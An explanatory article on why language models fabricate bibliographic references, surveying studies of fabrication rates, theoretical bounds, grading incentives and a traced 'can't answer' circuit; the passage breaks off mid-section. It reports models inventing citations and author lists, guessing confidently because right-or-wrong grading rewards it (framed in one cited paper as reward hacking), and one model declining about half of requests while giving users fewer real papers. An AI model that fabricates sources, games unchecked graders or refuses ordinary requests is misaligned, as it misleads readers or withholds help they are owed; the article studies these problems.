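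Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the same idea on more realistic documents. They used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and fictional documents that the models couldn't have seen. Each document's title served as its ID. In the simple version, they only added the title to the end of each chunk of text. In the full version, they also generated practice questions. Some gave the title and asked for a fact from the document, while others required an answer that drew on several documents and cited their titles.

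The table shows how many citations were correct for Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. In every case, the model was first taught to answer with citations.

| Questions based on | No further training on the documents | Titles added | Titles and practice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% |
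| Fictional documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% |

The scientific papers give the clearest evidence that knowing a claim and knowing its source are separate. The model's answers scored about 66% for accuracy with all three kinds of training, while its rate of correct citations rose from 0.6% to 32.6%. Neither adding titles alone nor putting the title after every fact helped much, although the second method had worked well on Khalifa's artificial biographies. Wikipedia is an exception because its titles are easy to guess. For example, an answer about Richard III probably comes from an article called "Richard III of England".

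Simply repeating the documents with their titles made the model better at naming a document it was shown, but not at naming the source of its own answers. In a separate test on the fictional documents, more repetition raised the share of complete documents it could name from 27.0% to 74.6%. When it had only the question and its own answer, the share of sources it could name fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With practice questions, it could name 95.2% of complete documents and 54.2% of the sources of its own answers.

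Larger models did better, but even the best result in the main tests was about 41%, for a 14-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia questions. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 scored 93.0% for accuracy on the scientific questions but gave no correct citations. The comparison is unfair because their models could choose only from a list of real titles, while GPT-4.1 had to write the title from memory.

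The practice questions took a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues generated 2.75 billion tokens of them from 390 million tokens of documents, about seven times as much text. Their longest training run took 320 GPU hours, compared with 43 for adding titles alone. At the same ratio, generating questions for the academic PDFs in Dolma 3 would add about 5.7 trillion tokens, nearly doubling the size of the training mix. Khalifa and colleagues suggest applying their own method only to reliable sources such as Wikipedia. Dolma 3 has just 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks, so this would take far less compute, but it would leave out most research papers.

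Training on titles didn't seem to damage the model's general ability much by itself. After training on only the fictional documents, the model became much worse at predicting Wikipedia text, but this happened even without titles, and the version with practice questions declined least. The narrow training data was probably the main cause.

### Why matching text doesn't find the cause

Another approach is to search the model's training data after it answers, without changing the model. OLMoTrace does this for models with open training data. According to Huang and colleagues, it finds training documents that contain stretches of the answer word for word, fast enough to use while reading the answer.

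When a tool finds a model's sentence in the training data, the match shows that the text was there, but not that the model wrote the sentence because of that document. If a model writes "spaced practice improves retention", the tool might find hundreds of pages with exactly those words. It would miss a page that put the same point as "don't cram", even though that page also helped the model learn the claim. If the matching page was a blog post without references, the reader would still have no study to look up.

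To find which document caused an answer, researchers have to work out what the model would have written without that document. In the made-up example, removing any one of the 10,000 pages and training the model again would almost certainly make no difference, because the other 9,999 still state the claim. No single page is the source of the model's knowledge in the way a paper is the source of a quotation. Retraining a large model for every document would also be far too expensive, so researchers estimate each document's effect from how it would change the weights.

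Those estimates don't always point to the documents that state the fact. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues, which found that the training examples that most influence an answer need not contain the fact, although the influential examples and those containing the fact overlapped more for larger models and larger collections of text. The titles a model is trained to give have the same limitation. Qwen had probably learned much of Wikipedia before Huang and colleagues added the titles, so a correct title shows that the article supports the answer, but the model may have learned the fact from another page.

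## What happens when a model is asked for references from memory?

When a user asks for a source, a model without a search tool will usually write a reference, whether or not a matching paper exists. How often the paper is real depends on the model, the subject and how narrow the request is.

### A survey that covers something else

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* by Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) doesn't discuss fabricated references, though researchers often cite it when they write about them. It defines hallucination as generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source material in the model's input.

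An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. For example, a news article says the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a model's summary gives the year as 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article doesn't mention, the addition is extrinsic even if true.

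The survey covers summaries, dialogue, question answering, descriptions of data, translation and image captions. The word "reference" appears often, but it means either source material or a target text, such as a summary written by a person, that researchers compare with a model's output.

The two categories don't fit answers from memory very well, because the model has no source document to contradict. If the user's question counts as the source, the real reference to the Cepeda review and the invented one to Harland and Voss are both extrinsic hallucinations, since neither can be verified from the question. Ji and colleagues note that research on question answering mostly treats world knowledge as the source, which would at least separate the real paper from the invented one.

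Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, credit the survey with defining hallucination differently, as fabricated text with little or no grounding in the training data. The preprint of the survey doesn't contain this definition, and its introduction conflicts with it by counting a phone number recited from the training data as a hallucination because the number wasn't in the input. By that standard, a perfectly memorized reference would also be a hallucination, while Agrawal and colleagues would call it grounded.

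### The first measurements

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) is a better source for early figures on fabricated references. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics, including the purpose of Stonehenge and the effect of Brexit on the UK economy. Each prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. The 84 papers contained 636 references, and they searched for every one. If an article seemed not to exist, they also browsed the journal issue that should have contained it.

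GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, most often in dates and in volume, issue or page numbers. The fabrication rate for journal articles fell from 73% with GPT-3.5 to 18% with GPT-4. The rate for book chapters was 70% with both models, though their papers cited only 33 chapters in total. One of GPT-3.5's papers included a warning that its bibliography entries were samples and didn't represent actual sources.

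In *Mata v. Avianca* that year, a US judge fined two New York lawyers $5,000 for a brief that cited several cases invented by ChatGPT. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) reports that the lawyers had believed the cases were real.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and even in 2023 the rate for a single model varied. GPT-4 did much worse when Agrawal and colleagues asked it for titles on 200 computer science topics. They found no match on the web for 46.8% of the titles. The topics were narrower than Stonehenge or Brexit, so there were fewer famous works to choose from.

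The rate can vary just as much within one field. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders. GPT-4o fabricated 4 of 68 references on major depression, 17 of 60 on binge eating disorder and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder. Researchers have studied depression far more than the other two, so references on depression probably appeared more often in its training data. Narrowing the question to digital treatments raised the rate for binge eating disorder from 17% to 46%, but had no clear effect across all three disorders combined.

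A model can fabricate few references and still make errors in many of them. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that the default version of ChatGPT-5 fabricated 195 of 2,736 references on orthopaedic topics (7.13%), but fewer than half of its references were completely correct. ChatGPT may have searched the web for some of these answers, so the results may not reflect memory alone.

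### How a false reference takes shape

A model writes a reference one token at a time, and each choice depends on the user's question and on everything the model has written so far. If the reference starts with the authors, its probability is a product:

P(reference) = P(authors) × P(year | authors) × P(title | authors, year) × P(journal | authors, year, title) × …

The vertical bar means "given". In this product, each part of the reference only has to be likely given the parts before it, so the finished reference need not match a real paper.

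The invented reference to Harland and Voss shows how this can go wrong. It starts with two ordinary surnames and 2009, a believable year for research on spaced practice. The title, *Spacing Intervals and Durable Learning*, joins two phrases common in that research. The *Journal of Educational Psychology* is a natural choice after such a title. The journal and year then make 101 the obvious volume number, because it was the journal's actual volume for 2009. Pages 512–530 give the article a normal length. A reader who checked only that the volume matched the year would find nothing wrong.

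The fabricated references that researchers have collected look much like real ones. Walters and Wilder found that only 2% of the fabricated articles named a journal that didn't exist. Every reference followed the same citation style, and the fabricated ones had the same kinds of formatting errors as the real ones. Agrawal and colleagues found that many false titles combined real ones. For example, "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" could combine a real title ending in "for Grid Computing" with another, "Access Control in Cloud Computing".

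Identifiers can be just as misleading. In the study by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o gave a DOI for 33 of its 35 fabricated references. Twenty-one of the DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects, and 12 led nowhere. A reader therefore has to check that a DOI leads to the right paper, not only that it works.

An early mistake can also cause later ones. During training, a model predicts each token from genuine text, but when it answers a question, it continues its own text, which may already contain errors. Ji and colleagues describe this mismatch, known as exposure bias, as a cause of errors that can grow as the text gets longer. If a model gives the wrong year for the Cepeda review, it may then give a volume number that matches that year.

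Walters and Wilder doubt that prediction is the full explanation. They argue that if ChatGPT only predicted text, we might expect errors in all its references, so perhaps the software tries to recognize references and copy them exactly. But prediction alone can produce a perfect copy. If a reference appeared thousands of times in the training data, the correct next token will usually be by far the most likely one. This would also explain why Niimi found GPT-4.1's references to highly cited papers much more accurate.

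Writing one token at a time isn't necessarily the problem either. Kalai and Vempala point out that any set of probabilities for whole documents can also be written as probabilities for each next token. A perfect model of real references could therefore start with "Cepeda" and then give almost no probability to titles Cepeda never published. Real models fall short of this, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that limited computation may make some sequences hard to complete truthfully.

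### Twenty-six models in 2026

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test, reported in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked models to supply it. The models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and had no web search. The prompts asked for the title, authors, journal, year and either a DOI or a PubMed identifier.

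The researchers searched for each title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and checked every close match by hand. They sorted the 24,518 responses into four groups:

| Outcome | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated: no paper with that title | 13,580 | 55.4% |
| Verifiable: a real paper, with an identifier that leads to it | 7,581 | 30.9% |
| Partial match: a real paper, but no identifier that leads to it | 2,948 | 12.0% |
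| Declined | 409 | 1.7% |

The new test included many small models and set a harder task, so its 55.4% rate could be close to GPT-3.5's in 2023 even if models have improved. Each biomedical passage needed a paper that fitted one particular claim, whereas a student paper on Brexit can cite any of hundreds of well-known works. The five models released in 2026 did better than the group as a whole but still fabricated 35.3% of their responses.

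The passages may have raised the rate. In 50 of the 69, the reference that the researchers removed was a published fabrication. A model could still answer with a real paper on the same point, but some of these claims may have had no good paper to support them. The other 19 passages had real references and served as controls. Topaz and colleagues adjusted the results for differences in which passages each model saw, and this changed little. That adjustment keeps the mix at 50 to 19, so it doesn't show how models would do if all the passages had real references.

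#### Real papers with invented authors

Even the verifiable references often had the wrong authors. The journal was correct in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. Usually the models got the first author right and made up the others. The high figures for journals and years apply only to references with a working identifier, which are probably the papers the models had memorized best. When the models named a real paper but gave no working identifier, they got the year right only 65.0% of the time and the journal 67.7%.

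An author list gives a model more chances to make a mistake than a journal name does. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each name right, given that the earlier names were right, it would produce a correct list of six authors only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The model could reduce this risk by giving one name followed by "et al.", which Topaz and colleagues accepted as correct.

Walters and Wilder found wrong author names in only 6% of GPT-4's references to real works. Part of the difference comes from how they defined a real work. A reference had to match or nearly match both a paper's title and its authors, so a real title with mostly invented authors could count as fabricated. Topaz and colleagues matched references by title first and then checked the names.

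Models that were equally good at finding real papers could differ greatly on the authors:

| Model | Verifiable share of responses | Correct authors among verifiable references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall result, with the title, identifier, journal, year and authors all correct in 54.6% of its responses. GPT-5.5 did so in 48.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 19.9%. The rate was 14.9% across all 26 models and 31.8% across the five from 2026. The researchers didn't check volume or page numbers, which Niimi found unreliable even for famous papers. They also didn't check whether the paper supported the passage, so some of the fully correct references may still be unsupported citations.

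Model size seemed to matter more than whether a model's weights were public. Whenever a developer had models of different sizes in the test, the smallest had the lowest share of verifiable references. The share was 2.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Mistral's smallest model, Ministral 3B, fabricated 98.4% of its responses and gave no verifiable references. DeepSeek-R1, which has public weights, fabricated 33.6%, a lower share than 10 of the 15 proprietary models did. But larger models often differ from smaller ones in their training too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

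#### What declining costs

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of all responses, but it also declined to give a reference in 52.1% of them. When it did give a reference, it fabricated it 21.3% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined in 14.9% of responses, and every other model in fewer than 3%. Responses from Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 included statements that the model couldn't supply reliable bibliographic information.

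In 100 requests, Opus 4.8 would give about 10 fabricated references and 38 to real papers, and decline the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, would give about 13 fabricated references and at least 77 to real papers, though most of those would have the wrong authors. So on these passages, declining more often prevented few fabrications relative to Sonnet 4.5 and gave the user far fewer real papers.

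Opus 4.8 fabricated a larger share of the references it gave than Sonnet 4.5 did. This suggests that it wasn't very good at choosing when to decline, because if it had declined mainly when it would otherwise have fabricated a reference, the references it did give should have been unusually reliable. But it could also be worse than Sonnet 4.5 at recalling papers. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know what Opus 4.8 would have written when it declined.

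### When the user asks for recent papers

Asking for papers from a particular period can make references much less reliable, with no visible sign of a problem. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian gave four models 144 questions from six groups of academic fields. The basic prompt was a request for one paragraph with five references. A second version added a limit on publication dates, usually a period of about five years and always ending in 2025. A third combined the date limit with a request for eight references in the style of a literature survey and an instruction not to claim access to memorized training documents.

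The table shows the share of references that the researchers' software confirmed in Crossref or Semantic Scholar:

| Model | Basic prompt | Date limit | All three constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.381 | 0.119 | 0.106 |
| GPT-4o | 0.235 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 0.090 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.008 |

With the date limit alone, at most 2.6% of any model's references fell outside the permitted years, and the references were still complete and well formed. A user who checked only the dates and formatting would therefore find little wrong with the list, even from GPT-4o, though the software could confirm only about 2% of its papers.

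When a prompt asks for papers from recent years, a model can easily write a year in that range because the prompt supplies it. Recalling a real paper from those years is harder, since recent papers have had less time to appear on other pages, and papers published after the model's training data ended can't be in it. The limit also rules out the older, famous papers that a model is most likely to have memorized.

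Asking for more references didn't always lower the confirmed share. When the prompt asked for a survey with eight references and no date limit, Claude Sonnet's share rose to 0.475, while Qwen's fell from 0.090 to 0.020. A survey of the main approaches to a subject probably calls for well-known papers, which would help a model that has memorized many of them.

The instruction about training documents changed the confirmed shares only slightly by itself. It did lead models, most noticeably Llama, to give fewer DOIs, which made their references harder to check. A company might add such an instruction for legal or commercial reasons and unintentionally make its assistant's sources harder to trace.

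The confirmed shares underestimate how many of the cited papers exist. The software labeled 36–61% of references "unresolved" because they only partly matched a database record. When the researchers checked 35 of these by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained uncertain. If the same proportions held for all the unresolved references, Claude Sonnet's share of real papers would be about 0.43 with the basic prompt and 0.18 with the date limit, which is still a large decline.

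### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala give a mathematical reason why a model that predicts text well may still have to make things up. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. Sentences like this are common, so such a model should give them some probability. But any new one the model writes will almost certainly be false, because no rule determines what a particular person had for lunch.

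Their argument starts with a way to estimate how many facts are missing from a sample. Suppose half of the lunch reports in a large collection describe a lunch that appears only once. An estimate devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good then implies that about half of all new reports will describe lunches that aren't in the collection. About half of the lunch reports from a well-calibrated model trained on that collection should therefore also describe lunches that aren't in it. The model has no way to distinguish which of these lunches really happened, and there are vastly more false possibilities than true ones, so nearly all of those reports will be false.

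The simplest version of the result holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training documents, divided by the number of documents, n. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of real text. With a million documents, the last term is only 0.007. Suppose half the facts appear once, the model is perfectly calibrated, and there are enough false possibilities to make the third term negligible. The model must then hallucinate in at least 49% of its statements of this kind.

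The result depends on the unseen facts being hard to guess. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a weaker version allows some unseen statements to be more likely to be true than others, but only up to a fixed factor. The theorem also covers only models that write without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala expect that real prompts could make matters worse, since some, such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", have no true completion. A request for a paper that supports a false claim is similar.

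Kalai and Vempala say their theorem gives no statistical reason why a model must invent titles, because few references should appear only once in a large collection of web text. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites may appear on CVs, university pages and several indexes. The exceptions are perhaps papers published in the last day or so. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may simply lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else it has to learn.

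Niimi's results fit this explanation, since GPT-4.1 often got references wrong for papers with fewer than about a thousand citations. The theorem doesn't cover a title that appears five times in the training data, but a model may still not memorize a title from that few appearances. Removing duplicate pages before training may also leave fewer copies of a little-known reference than Kalai and Vempala assume.

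Kalai and Vempala also say that post-training may reduce hallucination. Their theorem allows a model to hallucinate less if it becomes less calibrated, for instance by giving almost no probability to anything it can't recall. Such a model would predict ordinary text less accurately, but it could be a better assistant.

### Asking who wrote the paper

A model's own answers can help reveal which of its references are fabricated. Agrawal and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on 1,000 titles from each model. In the direct method, they asked the model ten times whether a paper existed and counted the yes answers. In the indirect method, they asked the model in three separate sessions who had written the paper, then had it estimate how much the three author lists overlapped.

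The idea comes from police interviews. Two witnesses may both say they saw a gun by chance, or because the question suggested it, but they are less likely to give the same detailed description of a gun neither saw. In one of the researchers' examples, a model credited "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" to Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session, and to Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

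Repeated answers help because a model's probabilities tend to be concentrated on one author list if it has memorized the paper and spread over many if it hasn't. If the possible lists have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that two separate answers match is:

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives the correct list a probability of 0.9. Two answers will then match at least 81% of the time. If it instead divides its probability equally among 20 invented lists, two answers will match only 5% of the time. The same reasoning explains why Naser found that references that recurred across attempts were more often real.

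Both methods worked well for GPT-4. Given one real and one fabricated title picked at random, the indirect method of asking for the authors would give the real one a better score about 88% of the time, and asking whether the paper existed would do so about 89% of the time. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking for the authors worked better. Combining the two methods gave the best results for every model, but the smallest Llama 2 model did poorly with both methods and with the combination.

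Agrawal and colleagues asked the model repeatedly, in new sessions, whether a reference was real and used the share of positive answers, which is more informative than a single yes or no. A user in a chat typically asks once, after the model has presented the reference as genuine. This difference may explain why, in earlier studies cited by Walters and Wilder, ChatGPT often gave wrong answers when users asked whether its references were real.

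The indirect method fails when a false title strongly suggests a famous author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times it was asked. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The answers agreed because a single wrong answer had most of the probability.

Asking a model for a paper's authors several times and comparing the answers can also lead to real papers being rejected. A model may recall a title correctly but not the authors, and then give a different list each time. This could be a serious problem in biomedicine, where papers often have many authors and the models that Topaz and colleagues tested got the full list right for only about half of the verifiable papers. Comparing only the first authors might work better, since the models usually had those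 right.

Agrawal and colleagues say their method is too expensive to be practical and that looking up a title in a publication index would be more accurate. Their experiment is more useful as evidence about why models fabricate references. If a model's answers show that a reference is doubtful, the model has some of the information needed to avoid writing it. The researchers therefore argue that changing how models generate text could reduce fabrication, even without changing what the models learn in training.

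### Fabricated references in published papers

Some fabricated references survive peer review. In an audit published in *The Lancet* in 2026, Topaz and colleagues examined 2.5 million biomedical papers and flagged thousands of references as suspected fabrications. One paper, on urinary diversion surgery, had 18 fabricated references out of 30.

In a separate audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, researchers estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated. They describe this estimate as conservative.

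The two audits cover about the same number of papers but draw them from different sources. The *Lancet* audit used the open-access part of PubMed Central, which is mostly biomedical journal articles. The larger estimate also includes three collections of preprints, which authors can post before journal review. It covers fields such as computer science and economics, where people may use language models more.

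The studies also measured different things. Topaz and colleagues say the references they flagged paired invented titles and authors with identifiers that led to unrelated papers. Such a mismatch is strong evidence against an individual reference, but a search for mismatches would miss a fabricated reference whose identifier is missing or leads nowhere. It would have missed 14 of the 35 references that GPT-4o fabricated in the test by Linardon and colleagues.

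The larger audit estimated how many references had no real paper behind them, which can include references without a misleading identifier. This approach catches more fabrications but is more prone to false alarms, because a real report may be missing from every database and people have always mistyped titles. Researchers therefore have to allow for how many references failed to match before chatbots became common, and their total depends partly on how they do this. The *Lancet* figure is better read as a count of particularly clear cases, and 146,932 as an estimate of the whole problem for one year.

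The larger audit also found that hallucinated references disproportionately credited already prominent scholars. One would expect this if models fill in the author field with names that often appear beside a topic in their training data.

Models seem to produce new fabricated references rather than repeat those already in print, though people could also be copying the same ones from paper to paper. When Topaz and colleagues gave models the 50 passages that had contained a fabrication in print, the new titles had little in common with the published ones (an average similarity of 0.34 out of 1), and only 0.1% of the identifiers overlapped. A journal that checked submissions against a list of known fabrications would therefore miss most new ones and would do better to look up each reference.

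## Does post-training teach models to avoid naming sources?

If developers penalize an assistant for false references but not for missing ones, "studies show" may become its safest option. The phrase makes a claim sound supported, and nobody can disprove it by searching for a title. In the closest test of this hypothesis so far, however, post-training made three families of open models cite sources far more often, although the questions called for sources and the study didn't count vague phrases.

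A penalty for false references is part of training for accuracy. "Safety training" usually means teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, and a question about study habits isn't harmful. Developers also train models for style, which could reduce references even without a penalty, because a model that learns from example answers without references will tend to leave them out.

### When the vague phrase scores better

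Suppose a grader gives a named reference 1 point if it is right and takes away c points if it is wrong, while "studies show" always scores v. If the model's reference has a probability p of being right, naming it scores on average:

p − (1 − p)c

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for naming the correct source and v points for a vague attribution, and deducts a penalty for naming a wrong source. If the model names the correct source with probability p, naming one scores p − (1 − p) × penalty on average. Naming is the better choice only if this is more than v. With invented values of p = 0.4 and v = 0.3, naming scores 0.4 on average when there is no penalty, which is better than being vague, but −0.2 when the penalty is 1, which is worse. The two choices score the same when the penalty is one-sixth of a point.

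Rearranging the inequality gives the probability above which naming pays:

p > (v + c) ÷ (1 + c)

| Penalty for a wrong reference | If the vague phrase scores 0.3 | If it scores 0 | If it scores −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% | naming always pays |
| 1 | 65% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 77% | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 86% | 80% | 70% |

Penalizing the vague phrase as well makes the model name more sources, but more of them will be wrong. If a correct reference scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a vague phrase −0.5, then a reference with only a 30% chance of being right still scores better on average than the vague phrase. Giving a separate score for admitting that it can't name a source avoids this problem. If that admission scores 0, the model does best by naming a source when it is more than 50% likely to be right and admitting it can't otherwise. "Studies show" is then never the best choice.

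All of this assumes that the grader checks the references. A grader that doesn't will score a fabricated reference the same as a real one, so naming a source always scores 1. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, argues that most training and evaluation doesn't check references because checking takes a lot of work.

Checking only some of the references may not be enough either. In the example with p = 0.4 and a penalty of 1, if the grader checks a share k of the references, naming a source scores 1 − 1.2k on average. A vague phrase worth 0.3 scores higher only if the grader checks more than 58% of references.

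### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Many popular tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam on which students do best by guessing when unsure. If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits uncertainty and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will get the higher score. A developer who picks models by score will therefore tend to pick it.

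The guesses can be very specific. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's PhD dissertation, all three got the title and year wrong. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question, deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and giving 0 for declining. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3. An answer with exactly a 75% chance of being right then scores 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 on average, so answering scores better than declining only when the chance is above 75%. This is the earlier inequality with v = 0.

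Right-or-wrong grading doesn't favour vague attribution. A model asked for the title of a paper on spaced practice scores nothing for "studies show", but might score by guessing a title. If it is asked whether spaced practice works, a correct answer gets full marks whether it names a study, credits "studies" or gives no attribution, so the grading doesn't push the model away from whatever habit it learned from web pages.

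*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It also claims that training on human preferences rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. If so, preference training would push models towards naming sources, since "Cepeda and colleagues (2006)" sounds more confident than "studies show".

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several post-training methods reduce hallucination, including for conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They offer an explanation for why models keep guessing after this training, but don't claim that the training makes hallucination worse overall.

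They also show why a model may struggle to know when to hold back. Imagine a set of statements, half of them valid and half picked at random from all the plausible errors. Let a base model sort them by treating a statement as valid if it gives it more than a certain probability. The model's own error rate when it writes then has a lower limit:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid statements ÷ plausible errors) − miscalibration

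If a well-calibrated model sorts 20% of the statements wrongly and could make far more plausible errors than valid statements, at least about 40% of what it writes will be wrong. An assistant can avoid this limit by declining to answer, and one that always declined would never give a false reference. But an assistant has to be good at sorting valid statements from errors to decline only when it should.

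Another option is to reward a model for saying how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that right-or-wrong rewards don't penalize guessing and often make models less calibrated. They had models give a confidence with each answer and added a penalty based on the squared difference between that confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). They report that this improved both accuracy and calibration.

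The same penalty could apply to references. If a reference is 40% likely to be right, a model that claimed to be certain would lose 0.6 points on average, while one that gave a confidence of 40% would lose only 0.24. The model would then have a reason to express its doubt while still naming the source, so the reader would have something to search for.

### A circuit for declining

Post-training can teach a model to decline, and researchers have partly traced how one model does it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. They broke its internal activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to a concept a person can recognize, and traced how the features affected one another.

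When the researchers used Haiku like a base model and gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it answered "Pickleball". When they asked it as an assistant which sport he plays, it apologized and said it couldn't find a record of him. A base model has to continue the sentence, and the name of a sport is a good guess, but post-training teaches the assistant not to guess.

In the assistant, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and unfamiliar names make them more active. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model reply "Basketball". To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features when asking about Batkin, and Haiku named an apparently random sport. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave an uncertain answer.

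The same thing happened with papers. When the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team, it answered that it couldn't do so confidently. When they asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy's name, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

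The circuit seems to respond to whether a name is familiar, not to whether the model can recall a paper by that person. This could make fabricated references more likely for well-known researchers than for obscure ones. The circuit may also do little when a user asks for a study on spaced practice, since the topic is familiar and the question contains no unknown name. That last inference goes beyond the examples Lindsey and colleagues describe.

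The circuit also doesn't explain vague attribution, because it makes the model reply that it can't answer, whereas an assistant that writes "studies show" still makes the claim.

Refusals of harmful requests come from different features than the "can't answer" features, which respond to missing information or a doubtful premise. Features for harmful requests led Haiku to refuse to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Both kinds of reply can begin with "I apologize", so a user could easily mistake a model's lack of knowledge for a safety rule.

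Lindsey and colleagues chose examples where their method worked, and they say it gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to make large changes to the features to affect the answers, and activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The circuit is probably only part of the explanation, even for Haiku.

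A model can also represent whether a question is answerable without acting on that information. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this representation is separate from the model's tendency to decline to answer.

Naboulsi found a similar signal for references in Tülu-3 8B, which the Allen Institute built from the base model of the same size. A simple classifier used the model's internal activity while it processed each reference. Given one real and one fabricated reference from questions it hadn't trained on, the classifier would rank them correctly about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on references. Developers may therefore be able to teach models to decline more selectively, but would probably need to train the models on references specifically.

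### Two answers about clothing

In a 2024 online discussion, two people described asking different Claude models whether ready-made clothing had declined in quality. Claude 3 Haiku answered that many studies showed it had. When the user asked for the studies, half of those it listed were fabricated, and the user could find only one that contained what the model had said.

The other person asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more capable model. It gave arguments on both sides, using phrases such as "some argue" to introduce them. When the user asked for studies, it warned that its details might be wrong and listed general areas of research. It then described a comparison of the seams and fabric of old and new T-shirts, which it tentatively attributed to researchers at a textile engineering department, but it couldn't provide the institution or the date.

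As the hypothesis predicts, Sonnet's answer contains a vague reference but no fabricated one. The reader learns that a study may exist but gets no author, title or year to look for. Still, the warning makes the answer more honest than Haiku's.

But this is only an anecdote. Sonnet was more capable as well as newer, and the two people may have worded their questions differently. The second conversation also took place on the Claude website, where Anthropic gives the model standing instructions that could account for some of the difference.

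### Training a model against fabricated references

A student project at Stanford tested what a real penalty does. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a program that looked up every reference in Crossref and OpenAlex. Each answer received this reward:

R = (real references − 2 × unmatched references) ÷ all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

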